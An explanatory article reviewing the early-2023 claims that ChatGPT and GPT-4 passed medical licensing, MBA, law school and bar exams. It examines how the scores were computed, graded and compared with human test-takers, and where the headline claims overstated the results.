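# The 2023 claims that ChatGPT passed medical, business, law and bar exams

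## The exam claims of early 2023 and the medical licensing study

The US company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next four months, clinicians, professors and OpenAI itself reported that ChatGPT, or the model that succeeded it, had passed or nearly passed exams taken by aspiring doctors, managers and lawyers in the United States. Four of these reports became the best known.

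| Date | Exam | Model | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 20, 2022 (preprint); February 9, 2023 (journal) | Sample questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) | GPT-3.5 | At or near the pass mark on all three parts |
| January 2023 | Final exam of an MBA course at the Wharton School, University of Pennsylvania | GPT-3.5 | A passing grade |
| January 2023 | Four final exams at the University of Minnesota Law School | GPT-3.5 | Passing grades on all four |
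| March 14, 2023 | A simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing exam for lawyers in most US states | GPT-4 | A score around the top 10% of test-takers |

ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at its release, and OpenAI introduced the successor model, GPT-4, in March 2023. The medical and bar results come from practice or simulated exams; neither model took a live licensing exam. The Wharton and Minnesota results are grades professors gave on final exams from their own courses.

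### How a model answers, and what a score means

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given an exam question, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Because the pick is partly random, the same question can get different answers when asked again. The probabilities come from training, which gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. OpenAI then had people compare alternative replies and trained the model further toward the ones they preferred. ChatGPT could not search the internet in its first months, so its information about medicine and law came from training.

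Exam results for models like ChatGPT may be affected by contamination, which occurs when test questions, or close variants, appear in the text a model was trained on. Developers collect web text in bulk, and this can include practice questions and answer keys from study sites and forums. A model trained on a question may reproduce the answer without being able to solve a new question of the same kind.

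The medical claim compares ChatGPT's score with a pass mark, the fixed score needed to pass, while OpenAI's bar exam claim is a percentile, the share of a stated group of test-takers who scored lower. A percentile changes with the group even when the answers stay the same. Examinees typically need about 60% of the questions right to pass the medical exam, but Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment* that this figure is approximate. The exam's makers convert raw marks to a scaled score, which corrects for the difficulty of each version, and set the pass mark on that scale.

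### What the medical study did

The USMLE has three parts, and a physician must pass all of them for a US license. Students usually take Step 1, which concentrates on basic science, after two years of medical school, and Step 2CK (Clinical Knowledge) in their fourth year. Step 3 comes after at least six months of postgraduate training. In *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on questions for all three. All but one of the researchers worked at AnsibleHealth, a virtual clinic for chronic lung disease. They listed ChatGPT as a co-author on the preprint, posted three weeks after ChatGPT's release, but not on the journal version.

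The team downloaded 376 sample questions that the exam program had released on its website in June 2022. They removed questions with clinical images, photographs or graphs, which ChatGPT could not read, and entered the rest in three formats. For the first, they deleted the answer options and asked an open-ended question, such as what the patient's diagnosis would be. The second was the original multiple-choice question, word for word. The third added an instruction to explain the choice and say why the other options were wrong. They opened a new chat for every entry so that one reply could not influence the next.

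Two physicians graded the replies independently, and a third settled the 21 items they disagreed on. On multiple choice, the two agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa above 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). On the open-ended replies, kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.81. The grading was not blind, since the graders knew that every reply came from ChatGPT. This hardly matters when a grader checks a letter against an answer key, but it matters more for an open-ended reply, where the grader had to judge whether the text identified the right concept and was specific and clinically sound. Four of the authors did the grading, and two of them had also conceived the study.

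### The answers that left the denominator

The graders could mark an answer right, wrong or indeterminate. In the scoring table attached to the preprint, Kung and colleagues (2022) define a multiple-choice answer as indeterminate if it is not one of the options, selects no option, or says there is not enough information to choose. For open-ended questions the category is much wider and covers any answer that is neither right nor wrong, "including generic advice". The paper reports every score twice. In the table below, the first percentage excludes indeterminate answers, and the second includes them but gives them no credit.

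| Format | Step 1 | Step 2CK | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 75.0% / 45.4% | 61.5% / 54.1% | 68.8% / 61.5% |
| Original multiple choice | 55.8% / 36.1% | 59.1% / 56.9% | 61.3% / 55.7% |
| Multiple choice with reasons | 64.5% / 41.2% | 52.4% / 49.5% | 65.2% / 59.8% |

Only the original multiple-choice row resembles the exam, and its Step 1 score depends heavily on whether indeterminate replies are counted. ChatGPT got 43 of 119 questions right, or 36.1%. Excluding the 42 indeterminate replies raises the score to 55.8%, entirely because the same 43 correct answers are divided by 77 instead of 119. The effect is larger in the open-ended format, where 54 correct answers are 45.4% of all 119 questions but 75.0% of the 72 that remain after 47 are excluded. For Steps 2CK and 3 in the original format, the gap is only a few points because ChatGPT gave far fewer indeterminate replies.

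The 60% pass mark applies to all the questions, including those left unanswered. USMLE's *Step 1 Sample Test Questions* (2021) and *Sample Test Questions Step 1* (2026) both advise candidates to guess when unsure, because a blank counts as wrong. Under that rule, ChatGPT scored 36.1%, 56.9% and 55.7% in the original format, all below the pass mark. Random guesses on the 42 missing Step 1 answers, with five options each, would have added about eight correct answers and raised that score to roughly 43%. The higher numbers are still useful because a reply that commits to nothing is a different failure from a confident wrong diagnosis, and the 55.8% measures how often ChatGPT was right when it did pick an answer.

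Six of the nine results in the table are above 60% if indeterminate answers are excluded, but only one is if they are counted. That result, 61.5% on Step 3, came from open-ended questions, which candidates taking the multiple-choice exam do not face.

The December preprint described ChatGPT as "comfortably within the passing range", but the February journal version described it as approaching that range. Press coverage mostly kept the stronger claim. Medical Xpress (2023) gave the scores as 52.4% to 75.0% and noted that indeterminate responses had been excluded, but that range mixes question formats, and the top figure came from questions with their answer options removed. The American Medical Association titled its article *ChatGPT passed the USMLE. What does it mean for med ed?* and reported a pass at 60% accuracy.

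### A puzzle in the question counts

The paper reports that 350 questions remained after screening, but its counts for the three Steps (119, 102 and 122) add up to 343. The percentages suggest that the Step 2CK count should be 109 rather than 102. Scores of 54.1% and 49.5% on that Step match 59 and 54 correct answers out of 109, but don't match any whole number out of 102. A count of 109 would also bring the total to 350.

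The Step 1 count is a more serious matter. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) and the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) run the exam together. Their June 2022 booklet, *Sample Test Questions for US Medical Licensing Examination Step 1* (2022), contains 119 questions, including those with pictures, so a count of 119 after screening means that the screening removed nothing. In the first version of the preprint, Kung and colleagues reported 93 Step 1 questions after screening, and Yaneva and colleagues also counted 93 text-only questions in the same release. Yet even the preprint's Step 1 percentages fit a denominator of 119, not 93.

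The most likely explanation is that about 26 questions about pictures ChatGPT never saw stayed in the Step 1 calculation. Kung and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. If so, 36.1% is an unfair score, and many of the 42 indeterminate replies may have been reasonable responses to a missing image. But ChatGPT still would not have passed. It had 43 correct answers in all, so it cannot have scored above 43 of 93, or 46.2%, on the text-only questions.

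### Concordance and insight

Kung and colleagues also graded ChatGPT's explanations. They called a reply concordant if its explanation supported the chosen answer and discordant if any part of it contradicted itself. In the format that required reasons, a concordant explanation also had to rule out every other option. Overall, 94.6% of replies were concordant. In the format with reasons, the rate was 99.1% for correct answers and 85.1% for wrong ones.

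The authors call high concordance a proxy for sound clinical reasoning. One reason to doubt this is that ChatGPT gave a consistent argument for its answer 85.1% of the time even when that answer was wrong. Concordance measures whether a text is internally consistent, which a model trained to continue text plausibly should be good at, and a student cannot use it to tell a right answer from a wrong one. The 85.1% figure also fits poorly with the authors' explanation that ChatGPT erred because it lacked information and wavered, not because it overcommitted to a wrong choice.

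The scoring table defines an insight as a valid passage in the explanation that does more than define a term from the question and needs deduction or outside knowledge. The graders found at least one in 88.9% of replies. They also computed a density, the number of insights divided by the number of answer options plus one. The mean was 0.458 for correct answers and 0.199 for wrong ones, or about 2.7 and 1.2 insights on a five-option question. This is some evidence that the explanations contained useful medical content, and that those for wrong answers contained less. But the graders scored accuracy first, so knowing an answer was wrong could have influenced how they judged its explanation. The study did not compare the explanations with textbook or human ones, or test them with students. The authors say only trials with learners could establish whether the explanations help people learn.

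### Were the questions new to the model?

Kung and colleagues wrote that it was "guaranteed" that the model had not seen the exam questions, because the questions came out in June 2022 and they understood the training data to end before January 1, 2022. They also searched Google for a random selection of the questions to check for copies indexed before that date. Massachusetts General Hospital, the lead author's hospital, repeated the point in its *Research Spotlight* (2023).

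The dates are good evidence that ChatGPT had not memorized the answers. Yaneva and colleagues, who work for the National Board of Medical Examiners and had every reason to look for flaws, accept that evidence as strong. "Guaranteed" is still too strong, because a release date shows when a set of questions appeared, not when each question was written. Yaneva and colleagues report that all the sample questions had once been used on live exams. Live exams are secure, but people who take them can remember and discuss the questions.

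The program had also published earlier sample booklets. The one from February 2021, well inside the training period, has 119 Step 1 questions, and Kung and colleagues do not report comparing them with the June 2022 set. The worked example at the front of the 2021 booklet, about a 32-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes and failing kidneys, also appears at the front of the 2026 booklet, with light edits and five answer options instead of ten. That example is not one of the 119 numbered questions, so it proves nothing about the June 2022 set, but it shows that a new booklet can contain old material. A random spot check would probably catch wholesale reuse but could easily miss a handful of old questions.

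Contamination is a smaller concern for this study than the number of questions used as the denominator for the scores. A handful of contaminated questions would not change the scores much, and memorized answers would be unlikely to produce such a low Step 1 result.

### The parallel study at Yale

A group based mainly at Yale tested ChatGPT at almost the same time and published a day earlier. Gilson, Safranek and colleagues, in *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, used the version of December 15, 2022 and left out Step 3. (Their 2024 *Correction* changed the title, a sentence of the abstract and the keywords, but none of the results.) They assembled four sets of questions. Two were samples of 100 from AMBOSS, a commercial practice question bank for medical students. The other two were the National Board's free questions for Steps 1 and 2CK,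 which came to 87 and 102 after the team removed items with images or with answers in tables.

ChatGPT scored 44% and 42% on the AMBOSS sets, and 64.4% (56 of 87) and 57.8% (59 of 102) on the National Board sets. These percentages are out of all the questions in each set. Whether or not the scores amounted to a pass, they were a real improvement over earlier models. On the same four sets, GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, did about as well as random guessing, and InstructGPT, which is more closely related to ChatGPT, scored between 35% and 53%.

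Gilson and colleagues concluded from the 64.4% that ChatGPT had achieved the equivalent of a passing score for a third-year medical student. That score came from only one of the four question sets. The set had 87 questions, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 74%. The AMBOSS figures are just as uncertain. *In-depth analysis of ChatGPT's performance based on specific signaling words and phrases* later tested ChatGPT on 2,377 AMBOSS Step 1 questions and reported a score of 55.8%, well above the 44% on the 100 questions Gilson's team used.

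AMBOSS records its users' performance, so Gilson and colleagues could also report percentiles. ChatGPT's 44% on Step 1 put it at the 30th percentile of AMBOSS users. When the team added the hint that AMBOSS offers to stuck students, its score rose to 56%, which put it at the 66th percentile. ChatGPT could therefore score below 60% and still outscore two thirds of the reference group, who were students practicing on hard questions. Without hints, its accuracy on Step 1 fell with difficulty, from 9 of 14 on the easiest questions to 0 of 9 on the hardest.

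Gilson and colleagues found that ChatGPT scored 64.4% on Step 1, while Kung and colleagues, counting every question, found 36.1%. Picture questions in Kung's total would explain part of the gap, but even the 46.2% ceiling on Kung's score leaves 18 percentage points unexplained.

### Sample questions and the real exam

The exam program responded on February 10, 2023, the day after the Kung paper appeared in the journal. USMLE (2023) found "insufficient evidence" for the claim that AI could pass the Step exams. The practice questions did not represent the breadth and depth of the exam, and the studies had left out questions with pictures, recordings of heart sounds and computer simulations of clinical work. The program was not surprised that ChatGPT did well on the remaining questions, since most of the medical knowledge involved is available online, and said it would not be surprised to see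 dramatic improvement.

Yaneva and colleagues report that the sample sets for Steps 1, 2CK and 3 have 120, 120 and 137 questions, while the real exams have roughly 280, 318 and 503. The program also controls difficulty less strictly in the samples than in the real exams. The Step 1 and 2CK samples were about as hard as the real exams, but the Step 3 sample was noticeably easier and had no questions covering the real exam's simulation component.

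They then reran the test between February 20 and March 19, 2023, entering each question three times and marking anything other than the single correct option as wrong. Kung's headline figures did not use this rule, yet ChatGPT did better under it than it had in Kung's study. On the full sets, including picture questions, it scored 61% to 64% on Step 1, 68% to 72% on Step 2CK and 58% to 64% on Step 3. On the text-only Step 1 questions, it scored 67% to 70%. It is unclear why ChatGPT did so much better than in December. OpenAI was updating it in those months, and Kung's team had varied the wording of some prompts. Chance also played some part, since ChatGPT answered 76 of the 377 questions correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another.

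Yaneva and colleagues judged these results consistent with a pass on Steps 1 and 2CK, but cautioned that the 60% pass mark is approximate. They thought at least two of the three Step 3 attempts would have failed a real exam. The claim that ChatGPT could reach the pass mark on part of the exam was therefore sounder than the study that made it famous. It was a low pass by human standards, since first-time candidates from accredited US schools average about two standard deviations above the pass mark. GPT-4 soon scored well above it, with 84.7% on a set of Step 3 practice questions in *Pure Wisdom or Potemkin Villages?*, compared with 56.9% for GPT-3.5 on a larger set from the same bank.

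## The Wharton and Minnesota finals, graded by their own professors

The medical sample questions came with an answer key, but final exams in business and law courses often ask for worked solutions or essays, which are graded on the professor's judgment. In January 2023, a Wharton professor and a group of professors at Minnesota reported how ChatGPT had done on their own finals. The Wharton professor knew he was grading ChatGPT's answers, while the Minnesota professors mixed its written exams in with their students' and graded them all without knowing which were which.

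### Five questions at Wharton

Christian Terwiesch teaches operations management, which covers how companies organize production, inventory and waiting lines. For *Would Chat GPT3 Get a Wharton MBA?* (2023), he pasted five questions from his MBA final into ChatGPT unchanged and graded the replies. When an answer was weak, he gave a hint and graded the new reply too. He called the model "Chat GPT3", but it was GPT-3.5.

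| Question | First answer | After a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest step in an iron ore plant | A+ | No hint needed |
| Inventory needed by an antiques business | A+ | No hint needed |
| Slowest step in a cranberry plant | C | B- |
| Average wait for a voting machine | "C range" | B |
| Correct statements about the Kanban method | A+ | No hint needed |

The iron ore question asks for the bottleneck, the step with the lowest capacity. ChatGPT correctly worked out that a reactor holding 200 tons for four hours can process only 50 tons an hour, less than any other step. In the antiques question, a business sells paintings for four times what it pays for them. ChatGPT divided the $3 million of yearly sales by four to get their cost, $750,000. It then divided that by 1.5, the number of times a year the business sells through its stock, and got the right answer, $500,000 of inventory.

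The cranberry question is harder because the plant handles two kinds of berries. It receives 1,500 barrels an hour, 70% of them wet berries that need drying. Trucks carrying 75 barrels each take 8 minutes to unload at one of five docks. Each dock therefore handles 60/8 trucks an hour, and the receiving station can take in 5 × 60/8 × 75 = 2,812.5 barrels an hour. ChatGPT used the wrong formula, 5 × 8 × 75, and also miscalculated the result as 300 instead of 3,000.

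ChatGPT named the dryer as the plant's bottleneck, even though a receiving station limited to 300 barrels an hour would have been the bottleneck instead. The dryer is the correct answer because it can process only 600 of the 1,050 barrels of wet berries that arrive every hour, and no other step has as large a shortfall. But ChatGPT never calculated the 1,050, and Terwiesch thought the answer deserved a C at best.

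Terwiesch then reminded ChatGPT to distinguish between wet and dry berries, and gave the new reply a B-. ChatGPT kept the figure of 300 and made a new mistake by naming destoning as the bottleneck for dry berries. The destoning machines can process 4,500 barrels an hour, while the separator, which dry berries also go through, can process only 1,200. Terwiesch doesn't mention this mistake in his comments on the reply.

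In the voting question, ten people an hour arrive at random and each uses the machine for five minutes on average, so the machine is busy 5/6 of the time. The standard formula for the average wait multiplies the average time at the machine by the busy share and divides by the idle share, which gives 5 × (5/6) ÷ (1/6) = 25 minutes. ChatGPT answered "50 minutes per hour", which is how long the machine is in use rather than how long a voter waits. After a hint to use queueing theory, it chose a relevant formula but stopped partway through the calculation. Terwiesch asked it to try again and gave a B to its answer of 30 minutes, which wrongly includes the voter's own five minutes at the machine.

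The next day, ChatGPT answered the original voting question correctly without a hint. Terwiesch wondered whether it had learned from his feedback or he had just been lucky. Chance variation between replies is enough to explain the correct answer.

### How much one grading decision matters

Kanban is a production method, associated with Toyota, in which a workstation makes something only when the next one signals a need for it. Terwiesch listed five statements about Kanban and asked which were correct. He wrote one of them, that Kanban will always reduce inventory, as a false "trick question", because a factory that circulates too many Kanban cards can end up with more inventory. ChatGPT endorsed the statement but added "if implemented correctly". Terwiesch liked the qualification and gave the answer an A+. A student who marked the statement correct on a multiple-choice test would have got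 the question wrong.

Terwiesch gave ChatGPT a B to B- overall but did not explain how he combined the five grades. In a simple average, which is not his own calculation, the first answers score 3.2 on a 4-point scale (A+ as 4, B as 3, C as 2), slightly above a B. If the Kanban answer scores zero, the average drops to 2.4, close to a C+. Terwiesch's overall grade lies between these two averages, so it is lower than his individual grades would suggest. Using the grades after hints would have raised the 3.2 average to about 3.5.

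Terwiesch also thought ChatGPT would have passed a waiver exam that once let students skip the course, though only "by a very small margin". His claim covers one course and is based on five questions he selected, and he did not grade any student answers alongside ChatGPT's. But he printed every question and reply, so readers can check his grading.

### A reworded question

Two of the five questions came from published teaching cases. Terwiesch had co-written the iron ore case in 2002, and the cranberry question was his shortened version of National Cranberry, a 1974 Harvard Business School case that is a standard example in business schools. ChatGPT's training text may well have included discussions of both, which could explain why it chose the dryer despite its own arithmetic. But the dryer's 600 is also the lowest hourly capacity printed in the question, so picking the smallest number would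 have produced the same answer.

Changing a question's wording is a better way to find out whether a model can solve that type of problem. In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell (2023) took a question on which ChatGPT had earned an A+ and wrote a new one testing the same concept. ChatGPT's reply was incoherent. She explained in a March 2023 interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Currents 088*) that she had kept the problem and changed the story around it. Exams for people rely on the assumption that someone who answers one question correctly can also answer a very similar one. Mitchell argues that this assumption may fail for language models, in which case an A+ on one question means less than it would for a student.

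Mitchell's retest is a single example, and chance may have played a part, since ChatGPT's answer to the voting question went from wrong to right overnight with the wording unchanged. In a brief trial described in an online comment, GPT-4 answered Mitchell's version correctly every time, though the comment did not give the number of attempts. If that result is right, the weakness Mitchell found was specific to GPT-3.5, but that is the model Terwiesch graded.

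### Four finals at Minnesota

The Minnesota experiment began when Jonathan Choi, a law professor there, asked colleagues to help test ChatGPT on real finals. For *ChatGPT Goes to Law School*, Choi, Hickman and colleagues used 95 multiple-choice questions and 12 essay questions from four courses. Choi generated the answers and did no grading. He used the same prompts throughout, asking for an academic tone, a certain length and, where the exam required it, references to real cases. For longer essays, he asked ChatGPT for an introduction and a table of contents, then one section at a time.

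The professors shuffled ChatGPT's exams with the students' exams and graded them blind. They removed ChatGPT's exams before setting the students' final grades. The tax exam was entirely multiple choice, so it did not need blind grading. To keep its questions confidential, the professor who gave the exam personally entered them into ChatGPT.

| Course | Format | ChatGPT's grade | Rank in class |
|---|---|---|---|
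| Constitutional Law | Multiple choice and essays | B | 36th of 40 |
| Employee Benefits | Essays | B- | 18th of 19 |
| Taxation | Multiple choice | C- | 66th of 67 |
| Torts | Multiple choice and essays | C- | 75th of 75 |

ChatGPT's average grade was a C+. It did somewhat better on essays, where it averaged the 17th percentile of the class, than on multiple choice, where it averaged the 7th. Students scored high on the multiple-choice questions. ChatGPT got 21 of 25 right in Constitutional Law, but that cannot have put it much above the 20th percentile, because its average over the three exams with such questions was the 7th.

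ChatGPT was particularly weak at mathematics. On the tax exam it got 8 of 29 mathematical questions right, about what random guessing among four options would produce, and 16 of the other 31. These scores may slightly overstate its ability, because Choi and colleagues tried three ways of asking the multiple-choice questions and kept the one that scored highest. Asking for just a letter produced 51 correct answers out of 95, compared with 47 when ChatGPT ranked its top three choices and 44 when it explained its reasoning. The differences were small enough to be due to chance.

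In its essays, ChatGPT usually stated the law accurately. It gave a solid explanation of a notoriously difficult part of the federal law on employee benefits, and it beat the class average on one technical short answer. It struggled most with finding the issues, which law exams typically bury in a long story. On one Constitutional Law question, it clearly identified only one of five issues. In Employee Benefits, it missed that an employer was too small for the rule to apply. It also tended to state a rule without applying it to the facts. In Torts, for example, it wrote that liability depended on whether the defendant had caused the injury, but did not discuss whether the facts showed that.

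Some of the marks ChatGPT lost had more to do with the course than with the law. It raised constitutional issues that the class had not covered, and it relied on a different case with the same name as one the class had read. A lawyer from another school who had not attended the lectures might have made similar mistakes.

### A pass near the bottom of the class

ChatGPT could pass all four courses while finishing at or near the bottom of each because Minnesota grades on a curve, and the average in each course was about a B+. The school limits how many A grades professors can give but does not require them to give anything below a B, and they rarely give a D or an F. The lowest-ranked of the 75 Torts exams could therefore still get a C-, which earns credit.

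A C+ average is still poor. It is about 2.3 on the 4-point scale, and the school puts students on academic probation at 2.6 or below. Kristin Hickman, one of the four professors, urged caution about calling the result a pass. In *Four Professors Reflect on their Globally Reported ChatGPT Experiment*, Nelson quotes her view that ChatGPT did "acceptably but not well".

The class ranks are more informative than the word "passed", but they need context. Minnesota was ranked 21st among US law schools, and 99% of its 2022 graduates passed the bar exam on their first attempt, so even a student near the bottom of a class there would probably become a lawyer.

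### What blind grading adds

Early evaluations of ChatGPT were often not blind. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) calls this a problem because ChatGPT is known for strange answers that graders can interpret in different ways. In the Kanban reply, for example, Terwiesch took "if implemented correctly" as a sign that ChatGPT had seen through his trick, but it could also be a stock phrase attached to a wrong answer. He wrote that he "fell in love" with ChatGPT on seeing its first answer. He might have given a student the same A+, but his study provides no way to check. At Minnesota, a professor's generosity or hostility toward AI could not easily affect the grades.

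Terwiesch's B to B- and Minnesota's C+ were given in different subjects, on different questions and under different grading standards, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of blind grading. To measure that effect, the same professors would have to grade the same answers with and without knowing who wrote them.

Minnesota's blinding was also imperfect. The graders knew that ChatGPT's exam was in the pile and may sometimes have guessed which it was. Choi and colleagues describe its essays as perhaps "suspiciously" well written for a timed exam, with no typos or grammatical errors.

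Even a blind grade is only one person's opinion. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability was 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17, where 1 would mean that differences in grades came entirely from differences between the essays. Nagl also cites evidence that longer answers and legal jargon tend to raise grades, which could help a fluent chatbot even under blind grading.

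Any single essay grade at Minnesota could easily have been a step higher or lower. But one professor's harsh grading cannot explain why ChatGPT came last or close to last in all four classes, including the one with no essays.

### Later law school results

In late 2023, Andrew Blair-Stanek and colleagues at the University of Maryland tested GPT-4-turbo, a version of GPT-4, on their law finals. Its answers would have received grades from B+ to D, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025). In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2025) found that GPT-4 performed like a mediocre student when given basic prompts, but that with the best prompts it outperformed the average student. With those prompts it also outperformed the average student who had access to AI, so student involvement did not necessarily improve the result on these exams.

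In spring 2025, the Maryland professors tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. They graded it on the same curve as their students, and it received three A+s, an A, an A-, two B+s and a B. Two of the lower grades had simple explanations. In Administrative Law, o3's training data did not include a recent Supreme Court decision that had overruled a central case. In Secured Transactions, the professors had accidentally left out a key part of the exam instructions. When they gave o3 all 70,000 words of a professor's class notes for one exam, it did slightly worse.

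These grades are far above those of GPT-3.5 at Minnesota, but the grading was less well controlled. The Maryland professors wrote that next time they wanted to grade "truly blindly". They planned to have the registrar paste the AI's answers into the normal exam software, and to have the AI make occasional spelling and grammar mistakes, as hurried students do. Those mistakes would make the AI's essays less suspiciously clean than they were at Minnesota.

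The professors repeated the experiment in spring 2026 with GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that it received two A+s, five other grades in the A range and a B+. The professors saw no noticeable improvement over o3 and suggested that progress on law exams might be leveling off, though they acknowledged that the difference could be noise. Eight grades are too few to show whether progress has slowed, and a model that already gets an A+ cannot raise its grade with a better answer.

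Law professors have also compared AI answers with their colleagues' answers instead of their students'. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas et al., 2026), sixteen US contracts professors wrote 40 questions of the kind students ask and answered them. They then judged 2,918 comparisons between human and AI answers without knowing which were which. On average, the AI answers won about 75% of the comparisons, and the models performed about as well as the best of the sixteen professors. However, the task was short-answer tutoring, which is easier to do well than a long exam essay with hidden issues, and polished writing may have helped the AI.

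## GPT-4's bar exam score and the disputed 90th percentile

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), which takes 12 hours over two days and has a maximum score of 400. Half the points come from the Multistate Bar Exam (MBE), a set of 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The written half consists of six essays (the Multistate Essay Examination, or MEE) and two practical tasks (the Multistate Performance Test, or MPT). In each practical task, candidates use a supplied file of facts and legal materials to draft a document such as a memo.

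OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 scored 298 on the bar exam and ranked in the top 10% of test-takers. The score has held up much better than the ranking.

### GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice half

In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (2022) tested a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI offered to developers. They bought an official practice exam for the MBE, the multiple-choice half of the bar exam, tried seven ways of asking the questions, and ran 107 sample exams. The model did best when asked to rank its top three answers. Its headline score was 50.3%, compared with 25% for random guessing and 68% for the average student. A candidate usually needs about 58% to 62% on the MBE to be on course to pass.

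GPT-3.5's 50.3% came from the best combination of prompt and settings. Across all combinations, accuracy was closer to 42% to 46%. GPT-3.5 got 63% in Evidence, close to the student average, but 35% in Criminal Law, where students averaged 71%.

When the model's first choice was wrong, its second was often right, and its top two choices included the correct answer 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Bommarito and Katz took this as a sign that the model was close to passing, and predicted that a language model might pass the bar within 18 months. GPT-4 was released less than three months later.

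### How GPT-4 reached 298

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's bar exam score as 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile, and GPT-3.5's as 213, at about the 10th. Katz and Bommarito, not OpenAI, ran the exam with two colleagues from Casetext, a legal AI company, and posted a draft of their study the same week as OpenAI's report. The final version is Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*.

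"GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" used a newer full-length practice exam from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) for the multiple-choice half. It used the essays and practical tasks from the real July 2022 exam for the written half.

| Part of the exam | GPT-4's result | Points |
|---|---|---|
| MBE (multiple choice) | 75.7% correct | 157 of 200 |
| MEE (essays) | 4.2 of 6 on average | 84 of 120 |
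| MPT (practical tasks) | 4.2 of 6 on average | 56 of 80 |
| Total | | 297 of 400 |

OpenAI's total is one point higher because it includes 158 points instead of 157 for the MBE, the multiple-choice half of the exam. States that use the exam set pass marks between 260 and 273, so either total would pass in all of them. GPT-4 beat the average student in five of the seven multiple-choice subjects and fell short in Torts and Constitutional Law.

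The 140 points for the written half are uncertain. GPT-4's average of 4.2 out of 6 is 70%, and 140 is 70% of the 200 points available. Real examiners instead scale the written marks to the MBE, so that both halves have about the same average and spread, as Martínez (2024) explains in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*. A 4.2 could therefore be worth more or less than 140, depending on how other candidates did on the same essays.

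### From a footnote to the top 10%

The draft and the published version both report that GPT-4 scored 297 points. In a footnote to the draft, the researchers wrote that, on a chart "generally available online", GPT-4 would have a score "approaching the 90th percentile of test-takers". The main text of the published version compares GPT-4 with the pass marks and gives no percentile for its total score.

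Other accounts soon dropped the word "approaching" and put GPT-4 in the 90th percentile. Illinois Tech, Katz's university, did so the day after GPT-4 came out, in the press release *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023). Stanford Law School did the same in April, in its own *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023).

The NCBE does not publish percentiles for the UBE. OpenAI said it had taken most of its exam percentiles from official score distributions, but Martínez found that none of the sources OpenAI cited covered the bar exam.

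The 90th-percentile figure fits a chart from Illinois. Until it adopted the UBE in July 2019, Illinois published percentiles for its own, similar exam, and candidates elsewhere used them as a rough guide. JD Advising, a tutoring company, relied on the February 2019 figures in *How to Interpret Your Bar Exam Score Report*. The February 2019 chart puts 290 at the 85th percentile and 300 at the 90th, so GPT-4's score of 298 falls at about the 89th. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) confirmed that the researchers used that exam as their benchmark.

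It is easier to rank high on the bar exam in February than in July. Most people take the exam in July, soon after law school, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeaters and 284 were taking the exam for the first time. Repeaters score much lower. On the Illinois charts, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4 scored higher than about 90% of a February group in which most people had already failed at least once.

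### Martínez's estimates

Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a law degree from Harvard, compared the same score with three other groups. He used Illinois's July 2018 chart for July candidates and estimated the score distributions for the other two groups.

| Reference group | Total (298) | MBE (158) | Written half (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
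| Illinois, July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's written half was slightly below average for a July candidate, and its strong multiple-choice score pulled up the total.

Martínez based the first-timer estimate on a mean and a standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. First-timers average 143.8 on the MBE. Because examiners scale the written half to match, he doubled this for a mean total of 287.6. He calculated the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate. His results put a score of 270 at the 31st percentile, which implies a standard deviation of about 35.5. A score of 298 is then (298 − 287.6) ÷ 35.5, or 0.29 standard deviations above the mean. In a normal distribution, about 61.5% of candidates score lower, which is close to his 62nd percentile.

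To compare GPT-4 only with candidates who passed, he removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark, which excluded the bottom 31% of first-timers and left 69%. GPT-4 outscored 61.5% of all first-timers, including that bottom 31%, so it outscored (0.615 − 0.31) ÷ 0.69, or about 44%, of those who passed.

This matches the 45th percentile in Martínez's tables, but his abstract gives the 48th. His tables give the 48th for a score of 300, so he may have used a rounded score in the abstract. Most news stories repeated the 48th. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* also wrongly applied it to first-time candidates.

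Martínez's estimates assume that scores follow a normal distribution, that first-timers' MBE scores are as spread out as those of all July candidates, and that New York's pass rate can stand in for the country's. The first-timer figure is not very sensitive to these assumptions, because GPT-4's score of 298 is close to the mean. A standard deviation of 30 would put GPT-4 at the 64th percentile, and one of 40 would put it at the 60th. An error large enough to raise the estimate to the 90th percentile is very unlikely.

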